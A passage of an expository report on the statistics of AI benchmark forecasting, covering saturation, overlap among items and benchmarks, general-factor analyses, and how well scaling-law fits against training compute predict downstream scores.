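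Telling the two kinds of slowdown apart requires evidence from outside the saturated benchmark. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on a task about training a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic. If HLE scores had levelled off at this release, METR's assessment would have been a good reason not to attribute the plateau to the model.

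When capability rises quickly, a benchmark can also go from too hard to nearly saturated in a short time. Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 then scored 88% on a revised version of that tier. Even allowing for the revision, forecasters had little time to collect several well-measured data points from the tier, and the next model can improve on Fable 5's score by at most 12 percentage points.

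Stricter grading can spread the top scores out again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts arranged in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. However, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get four independent attempts all right 85% to 92% of the time, so the stricter score mostly magnifies the same few errors. It makes differences in reliability easier to see, but forecasters still need harder items to measure further gains in ability.

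## What does overlap among tasks do to a trend?

Similar items within a benchmark make its score less precise than the same number of dissimilar items would. Averaging similar benchmarks gives too much weight to the abilities they share, because an ability that three benchmarks test counts three times.

### Families of similar items

Benchmark writers often produce items in families, such as paraphrases of one question or several questions about the same passage. A model that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too, so each extra one adds less information than an unrelated item would. For n items in families of m, the effective sample size is

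n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the marks of items in the same family. If ρ is 0, every item counts in full. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single item.

If a benchmark has 200 items in families of five, with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 3 and the benchmark carries as much information as about 67 independent items. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 6.1 points. Ignoring the families gives 3.5 points, which makes the error bars too narrow. Even a weak correlation matters when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on the statistics of safety tests, calculates that families of 25 with ρ = 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the number of items.

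In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on three benchmarks using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the error ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | True error ÷ naive error | Equivalent independent questions |
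|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP, but its score is more precise relative to how much marks vary between questions.

If every model takes the same items, overlap harms a trend less than the table suggests. A benchmark that happens to contain many easy families raises all the models' scores together, which moves the whole curve up without changing its slope much. Miller therefore recommends calculating the error of the difference between two models from their score differences on each question, still allowing for families. But families can also make a curve rise in jumps. With 40 families of five, a model that learns to handle one more family gains 2.5 points at once, whereas a single independent item would add half a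 point.

### Ranking models takes fewer items than measuring them

Researchers also call items redundant if removing them does not change how models rank. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, gives the example of two word problems, one about spools of thread and one about socks. Both ask what percentage of a collection is a certain colour, so a model that can solve one can probably solve the other.

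Benchmark items can rank AI models the same way without being duplicates. Under the Rasch model, a stronger AI model is more likely than a weaker one to answer any given item correctly. Each item still has its own random error, so dropping items makes the score less precise.

*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines 18 benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. On average, a random half of the items was enough to reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.95. Fitting a trend requires the scores themselves, and predicting those to a similar standard (an R² of 0.95) took more than 90% of the items.

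A carefully chosen subset of items can predict full benchmark scores better than a random one. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped near-duplicates and then searched for the subset that best predicted models' full scores. With 50 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, their typical error was 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 for a random 50. With 500 problems, it was 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for a random 500. But they tuned these subsets to models on an existing leaderboard, and subset scores could stop predicting full scores if a later model improves on the omitted items.

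### The same models, speeding up or slowing down

In the made-up example below, four successive models improve at both knowledge and coding, but the knowledge gains shrink while the coding gains grow. The last three columns show averages over different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Coding | One benchmark of each | Three knowledge, one coding | One knowledge, three coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
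| 1 | 40 | 12 | 26 | 33 | 19 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 76 | 32 | 54 | 65 | 43 |
| 4 | 88 | 48 | 68 | 78 | 58 |

With one benchmark of each kind, the average rises by 14 points each time. With three knowledge benchmarks and one coding benchmark, it rises by 17, 15 and 13 points, and with three coding benchmarks and one knowledge benchmark, by 11, 13 and 15. A forecaster could report steady progress, a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on how many benchmarks of each kind people happened to write.

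Checking correlations would not reveal the problem. Knowledge and coding scores rank the four models identically and have an ordinary correlation of 0.97, yet their trends curve in opposite directions.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found double counting in real averages. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills a robot might need, such as judging distances or pointing to an object in a picture. Two of the benchmarks test pointing, and their rankings of the models correlate at 0.86. Another two, on spatial relations and visual perception, correlate at 0.88. A plain average of the 12 benchmarks gives pointing two twelfths of the weight and spatial reasoning from video only one twelfth.

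When the researchers replaced each of these pairs with its mean, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, while Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. The researchers don't claim the new ranking is the correct one. Some of the movement may also come from gaps in the data, since models needed only eight of the 12 scores to be included. Still, such changes could shift a trend line through the best average to date, because they can affect which model holds the record.

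### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the rank correlation between two benchmarks, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on both. Differences in difficulty don't affect it, but it can miss overlap that is spread over several benchmarks.

A second method predicts scores on each benchmark from scores on all the others, leaving out one model at a time and checking the prediction for that model. In the physical AI audit, the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 73% of the variation in one of the pointing tests but only 32% in RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. A low figure can mean that a benchmark tests something unusual or just that its scores are noisy.

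The effective dimension summarises a whole set of benchmarks in one number. It starts from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If these components account for shares s₁, s₂, … of the variation, then

effective dimension = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …).

The effective dimension of a set of benchmarks is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and K if K components have equal shares. When every pair of K standardised benchmarks has the same correlation r, it equals K/(1 + (K − 1)r²), which resembles the formula for effective sample size. Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.72 have an effective dimension of about 1.7.

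*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found an effective dimension of 1.66 in the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models. Dropping MMLU-Pro, which had a rank correlation of 0.96 with BIG-Bench Hard, changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02. Dropping IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

Despite this overlap, which model came first depended on the weights. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of the draws. The model with the best plain average ranked 441st on MATH.

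Labels don't reliably show how much tasks overlap. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics, but the average correlation between subjects is 0.95. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, yet it had the highest effective dimension of the 22 benchmarks in the study. Noise in 0-or-1 grades inflates its raw value of 29, however, and only about eight components exceeded what chance would produce.

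A set of benchmarks can have a low effective dimension even when one of them measures an ability that doesn't move with the others. If 11 of 12 benchmarks are perfectly correlated and the twelfth is independent of them, the effective dimension is only 1.18, so the set looks almost one-dimensional.

### Filling in missing scores

If benchmarks overlap heavily, we should be able to predict scores that nobody has measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible scores. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to the logit scale, gives each model and each benchmark its own offset, and adds a correction based on two hidden factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

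Two factors worked better than one or three. The first roughly tracks general capability, and the second places long-document and coding benchmarks towards one end and web search and competition mathematics benchmarks towards the other. The researchers also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in every block of complete data. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because one block had only six models, and five components can fit any six models perfectly.

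They also ran a test closer to real use. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed five of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 4.83 points with five scores revealed and 2.57 with ten. But the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten would make almost half the errors zero, so the typical error on the remaining scores must be larger than 2.57.

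An error of around 5 points is small enough for deciding whether an expensive benchmark is worth running, but too large to separate leading models that are a few points apart. A score predicted from other benchmarks also cannot show that the benchmark it estimates has started to follow a different trend, so filling the gaps in a historical series with predicted scores would make the series look more like the general trend than it may have been.

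### A general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor behind this pattern. Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Later estimates of its share of the variation range from about 66%, in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), to 85%, in a paper by Zeng and Papailiopoulos. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor with 75% of the variation.

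Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains a smaller share of the variation, about half, in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. The second component, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that did well on agentic tasks and lower for models that did well on vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were OpenAI's. If the pattern is real, some of the variation that general capability doesn't explain reflects what each company chose to work on.

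The general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Past scores would look much the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ because in the contingent case an ability stops following the common trend once developers stop investing in it.

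Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics. One possible test is to write a benchmark for an unusual task and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group contains only four models, and with so few, the first component would typically explain about 60% by chance even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then.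 The weakening may be real, but these data are weak evidence for it.

### Large models and small ones

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose two abilities both improve with model size but otherwise vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If differences in size add a variance of V to each ability, the correlation between them is

r = V/(V + 1).

The same benchmarks can give different correlations depending on which models are in the sample. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, V might be 9, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among models of similar size, V might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.20.

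*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard data largely reflects model size. It proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores. Under this approach the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than those from Ruan and colleagues' principal-component method.

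To separate general from specific overlap, Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general capability from nine other benchmarks, on subjects such as reading documents and general knowledge. Removing the effect of general capability cut the average correlation between the 12 physical AI benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25. The two pointing tests still had a correlation of 0.80, so they seem to test the same skill. The correlation between ERQA, a test of planning for robots, and EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations, fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

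A correlation between two tasks can change sign in a narrower group of models. Across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, models that did better on MATH also tended to do better on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, with a correlation of 0.50. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Model size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although Sha and Zhao introduce the change as an effect of size. After they adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset. How models got into the subset, or how their developers trained them, must matter too.

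Tasks sometimes overlap less among strong models than among weak ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the top 50 and bottom 50 models on MMBench, a test of image understanding, and found that scores on its categories were much more strongly correlated in the bottom group. They suggest that weak models improve at everything together, while strong ones differ in what they do best. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the effective dimension, which is higher when tasks overlap less, fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The high value for the weakest models doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation, though guessing may account for some of it.

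Forecasts of frontier capability concern only the few most capable models. A correlation of 0.9 between two abilities across thousands of open models of every size is therefore weak evidence that those abilities will improve together in the next few frontier releases.

### A clearer common trend, with less detail

Overlap makes a common trend easier to estimate. If six benchmarks measure the same ability and each score has an independent error of 3 points, their average has an error of 1.2 points. Overlap also helps forecasters compare models tested on different benchmarks and notice suspicious results. A model that scores far above what its other results predict may have been trained on the test questions. These benefits do not establish whether the shared components can be extrapolated to stronger models.

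Averaging benchmarks can hide an ability that has its own trend. If 11 benchmarks rise by 10 points a year and a twelfth doesn't rise at all, the average still rises by 9.2 points. If the twelfth instead jumps by 40 points, the average rises by 12.5, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Someone worried about that ability would need to plot it separately, and one benchmark gives a much noisier trend than twelve.

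## How often do fits against training compute extrapolate correctly?

When all the models share one training recipe and the small ones already beat chance, forecasts of benchmark scores at up to about ten times the compute usually miss by a few percentage points. Forecasts for single benchmarks sometimes miss by 10 points or more. Some researchers have called such fits accurate and others have called them unreliable, largely because they tested different things.

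### Two routes from compute to a score

The two-stage fit goes through loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted it with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. L is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, in bits per byte. A second curve converts it to a score:

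score = b − a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The score approaches b (near 100%) at low loss and b − a (near the guessing rate) at high loss. The curve is steepest at L₀.

The direct fit leaves loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Suppose Q is 30% at some level of compute and 50% at ten times as much. Then −ln Q has fallen from 1.20 to 0.69, and every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.58 again. The next two scores would be 67% and 79%, and the two before the first would have been 12% and 3%. The formula therefore gives an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. It assumes that a perfect score is possible and that developers keep the ratio of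 training tokens to parameters fixed.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in the score

An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score most where the score curve is steepest. The slope there is a·k/4. For Bhagia and colleagues' curve on ARC Challenge, 0.05 bits per byte of extra loss at that point lowers the predicted score by about 6 points.

That is roughly what happened when they forecast the ARC Challenge score of a model with 7 billion parameters. They overestimated its loss on the benchmark by 7%, or about 0.05 bits per byte, which lowered the forecast by about 6 points. The curve they used to predict score from loss was also about 5 points too low at the model's true loss. Together, these errors put the forecast 10.4 points below the real score.

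Errors can also cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the loss forecast was off by 11.4% and the score curve by 4.3%, but the combined forecast was off by only 1.8%. An accurate combined forecast is therefore weak evidence that either curve is right.

Some kinds of loss make the problem worse, including one Bhagia and colleagues also tried, which takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a model with a loss of 0.69 did no better than guessing, while a model with a loss of 0.65 scored 83%. Because this range is so narrow, a 0.6% error in the loss became a 2.9% error in the score.

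### Early attempts

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, used a simpler test than curve fitting: whether the tasks on which DeepMind's Gopher models improved most up to 7 billion parameters were also those on which they improved most from 7 billion to 280 billion. The correlation was about zero. It was also near zero for other pairs of models, including Google's PaLM, where the gains from one increase in model size explained 4% of the variation in gains from the next.

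Commenters blamed noise, and the author had a reasonable reply. The middle model's score enters both gains with opposite signs, so a lucky result there inflates one gain and shrinks the next. Pure noise should produce a negative correlation. If each task has its own true gain, the same in both steps, with variance V across tasks, and each score has error variance σ², the correlation is

r = (V − σ²)/(V + 2σ²).

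The correlation is −0.5 when there is no real difference between tasks, and 0 when V equals σ². So a correlation of zero is compatible with real, predictable differences about as large as the noise. The author thought it unlikely that the differences and the noise would balance every time.

The formula also assumes steady gains, but scores on an S-curve don't rise steadily. A task that has just jumped from 27% to 73% has at most 27 points left to gain. The test therefore shows only that the last gain is a poor guide to the next one, not that no curve can predict scores. One commenter also pointed out that using dozens of tasks doesn't help much when all the comparisons involve the same few models.

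Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-curve from loss to score, and tested the curve on larger models held out of the fit. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the average error was 6 points at ten times the compute of the models used in the fit.

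Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but far higher for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Forecasting a task also required models that had already made some progress on it. Because Epoch AI calculated the losses from a formula instead of measuring them, any differences in data quality between developers probably added to the errors.

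### Averages and single tasks

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* removed those differences by training its own models. It fitted both stages to small models, then predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute to train as all the small ones together. The table gives the forecasts' errors as a percentage of the large model's true error rate, for three sets of training text.

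| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag items wrong, a forecast that is off by 80% puts the error rate at 54% or 6%. Forecasts of the average across tasks were still very good, because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others.

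The 0.05% error is probably partly luck. The forecasts for the other two averages missed by more, and the forecast for a smaller model trained on far more text missed by 3.6%. Fitting the score curve without the largest of the small models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, raised the error from 0.05% to 10.64%. The researchers had also chosen the 17 tasks from 46, keeping those on which a model of about 150 million parameters beat chance by at least 10 points.

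Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast how two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on eight individual benchmarks. Training the 16 small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts for both larger models were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four benchmarks, the errors ranged from 3 to 11 points. The average error across all eight was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

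It isn't obvious which loss to use. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with the loss on ordinary web text, the average errors fell to about 2.0 and 3.5 points. But the errors rose on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most items, so they still recommend the loss on correct answers as a general rule.

One possible warning sign that a forecaster could check in advance is how much a small model's loss fluctuates between its last checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, larger fluctuations tended to go with larger errors in the score curve, with a correlation of 0.82. Most of this correlation comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is about 0.33.

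All these scores came from comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. When the ladder models must reply with an option's letter instead, they score at chance, so their scores show no trend to fit. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores in the letter format to within 0.4 points, but they used checkpoints from the target models' own training, up to halfway through the smaller model's run and a quarter of the way through the larger model's.

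### Close fits on 18 of 46 tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from which the earlier researchers had picked 17. They plotted each task's score against loss and found that scores on 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly along the expected curve. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were very noisy, or jumped.

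Lourie and colleagues' 39% is the share of the 46 tasks whose existing results lay close to the curve. It is often used as the share of forecasts that succeed, but they didn't hold out larger models and test whether the curves predicted their results. A task with noisy results can also still have a usable trend. Many of the 28 irregular tasks may have been too hard for the models, since small models didn't beat chance by 10 points on most of the 46.

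Their other findings are harder to dismiss. Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on the same held-out text, called the validation set. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the validation set was C4, but worse when it was computer code.

The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the loss axis changed. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on it predict code better without necessarily being better at conversation. This shifts their points towards lower loss, which makes their CoQA scores look low for their loss. Consistent with this, *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) which found that loss corresponded to capability across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer,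 as long as the training data stayed the same.

Task setup also mattered, so a benchmark that gives a smooth curve in one laboratory may not give one in another. Of the ten tasks that appeared both in these experiments and in the *DataDecide* collection, three showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the original experiments, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide*, though Lourie and colleagues attribute this to a narrow range of losses. On MMLU, both trends rose but differed in shape and noise.

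### A simpler curve that did better

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct fit on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming tests that require a written answer. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6·10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage fit.

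A breakdown by benchmark gives a slightly higher average error, 2.0 points. The forecast was within 2 points on eight of the 12 benchmarks, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. A small error in points can still be large relative to a low score. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, or 13% of the true score.

A more flexible direct formula, which allows the trend to bend once, did better on six benchmarks and worse on the other six. Its average error was slightly higher.

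Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors for the two-stage fit's results. That may be only part of the reason, because on average their two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less well. Bhagia and colleagues' own two-stage fit had an average error of about 4 points when forecasting models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. It did about as well while extrapolating much further, although on easier kinds of benchmark.

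Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a direct fit and found it less robust, the opposite of Apple's conclusion. They fitted a formula with seven adjustable numbers to the 16 finished ladder models, and on CommonsenseQA it predicted that model size made no difference. Apple's formula has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to many more training budgets. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a direct fit can work well if it is simple but can fail badly if it is complicated and there are few models to fit.

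Apple's researchers excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they say extrapolation becomes reliable only past a level of compute that differs from task to task. Models trained on C4 alone stayed near chance on mathematics and code. When the researchers let the ratio of tokens to parameters vary, using a formula that treats the two separately, the average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models or anything that happens after pretraining.

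### Learning the curve from other training runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of choosing a formula. The team, which includes the three researchers who wrote the reality check on the 46 tasks, trained the network, called NeuNeu, on the score histories of 144 *DataDecide* training runs. NeuNeu predicts a model's later scores from the model's past scores and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict score from average loss.

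In these tests, NeuNeu used the scores from the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores for the remaining 80%. It does not predict a large model's scores from those of small models, so its predictions come too late to help a developer decide whether to start an expensive run, though they could help in deciding whether to stop one.

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which removed any error from forecasting it. But the curves were also at a disadvantage because, unlike NeuNeu, they didn't use the run's own early scores, which turned out to be very informative. On the ten benchmarks listed separately in the paper, the average error was 3.6 points for the logistic curves and 1.8 for NeuNeu. A version of NeuNeu that saw only past scores had an average error of 2.1 points, so about four fifths of the improvement over the logistic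 curves came without any information about loss.

Always guessing a benchmark's average score from the training runs would have given an error of about 5.5 points on the same ten benchmarks. The 3.6-point error, obtained with perfect knowledge of the loss, is not impressive by comparison. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on models from other developers as on new runs of familiar models.

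NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the 80% expected. Few of the other fits come with a range that has been tested.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

| Study | Scores predicted | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times the compute | Average error of 6 points |
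| *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* | Average of 17 tasks | 20 times the compute | Off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight multiple-choice benchmarks | About 80 and 200 times the compute | Average errors of 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tasks | No held-out models | 39% fitted closely |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, some with written answers | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error of 1.5 points |
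| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks | From 20% to 100% of the same run | Average error of 2.0 points |

The most pessimistic and most optimistic figures come from the same experiments, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from the choice of tasks and the criterion for success. Averaging 17 preselected tasks gave a nearly perfect forecast, while judging all 46 tasks individually gave a success rate of 39%.

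The selection of tasks also makes the other good results look better. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their eight benchmarks because the measurements were noisy, and Apple dropped runs that scored near chance. These choices are sensible for a developer who wants a forecast that works, but the resulting error rates don't apply to a benchmark that someone picks because the capability it measures matters, such as one on which small models still fail.

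Apple's results don't fully resolve the disagreement, because each of its fits used a single recipe. Lourie and colleagues showed that the relation between loss and score can change with the training text and the task format, and the poor results of the logistic curves on unfamiliar models also suggest this. The evidence supports extrapolating within a recipe, over a modest distance, once scores are clearly above chance. It provides little basis for predicting the scores of frontier models after reinforcement learning, because none of these studies tested such predictions.

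### When the compute axis moves

Frontier developers change their recipes between releases. The gains Patel and Han measured are large enough that a curve fitted to older models can give the wrong score for a newer one, even on a well-chosen benchmark.

The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from OpenAI's loss figures shows how abruptly the trend in loss can change. A two-stage forecast that extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have started from too high a loss and probably underestimated the scores. Extending the new trend is also risky, because loss will soon fall more slowly again if the break was a one-off catch-up, as gw suggests. Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether OpenAI used much more compute or used it better, so they don't know whether the law relating loss to compute has changed.

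Pretraining loss isn't enough to predict a model's capability score either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A curve that predicts scores from pretraining loss alone would give both models about the same score.

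When developers don't publish their models' training compute, forecasters rely on outside estimates, which can be wrong. Errors that change over time can distort the fitted slope, but overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not affect it.

Suppose a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A forecaster has the correct compute estimate for an older model, but an estimate three times too high for a newer model that used ten times as much. The models then seem to be 30 times apart in compute, and the fitted slope is only 6.8 points per tenfold increase. Better test items or smoother scoring wouldn't correct the slope, because the error is in the compute estimate.

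## How can a trend be fitted when smaller models score near zero?

Suppose three models score zero on a 256-item benchmark, and each took ten times as much compute to train as the one before. The largest could still have a true success rate of 0.2%, because a model with that rate would score zero 60% of the time. Many logistic curves pass through 0.2% at the largest model's compute. The three in the table differ only in slope, which is the gain in ability, in logits, from each tenfold increase in compute.

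| Slope | Chance that all three models score zero | Forecast at 1,000 times the largest model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 4% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 58% | 94% |

The zeros are about equally likely under all three curves, so a forecaster can't use them to decide whether to expect 4% or 94%. Continuous scores keep changing while the grade stays at zero, but they are hard to convert back into a grade. Several groups have instead kept the original grade and looked for ways to detect rare successes or make them more common.

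### Averaging the logarithm of the pass rate

To forecast GPT-4's coding ability, OpenAI had smaller models attempt each HumanEval problem many times, took the logarithm of each pass rate, and averaged the logarithms. The fitted law was

−mean(ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so early progress on hard problems affects the average.

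OpenAI fitted the trend to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

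The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. The method therefore works for low pass rates but not for zeros, and OpenAI left out the 15 problems that a forecaster would most need help with.

Like average loss, the average logarithm predicts the ordinary score poorly when problems differ widely in difficulty. Grouping problems by difficulty, as OpenAI did, reduces this error.

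### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let the number of attempts depend on the problem. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until r of them are correct and records the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. Easy problems need few attempts, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

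The researchers trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. One forecast used a single curve for the average pass rate, and the other used a separate curve for each problem.

| Benchmark | True pass rate | One curve | A curve per problem |
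|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper highlights the first row, where the forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value, but the same method was off by 19% in the last row. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short distance, since the largest model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. For problems that the small models rarely or never solved, the researchers made up for the lack of data by using the loss on the reference answer, so these forecasts didn't rely on sampling alone.

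On hard problems, r/K tends to overestimate the pass rate. It averages about twice the true rate when r = 2, and nearly five times the true rate when r = 1 and that rate is 1%. This bias should harm a forecast less if the target model's score comes from the same formula, but the pass rates in the table may be too high. For r = 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias.

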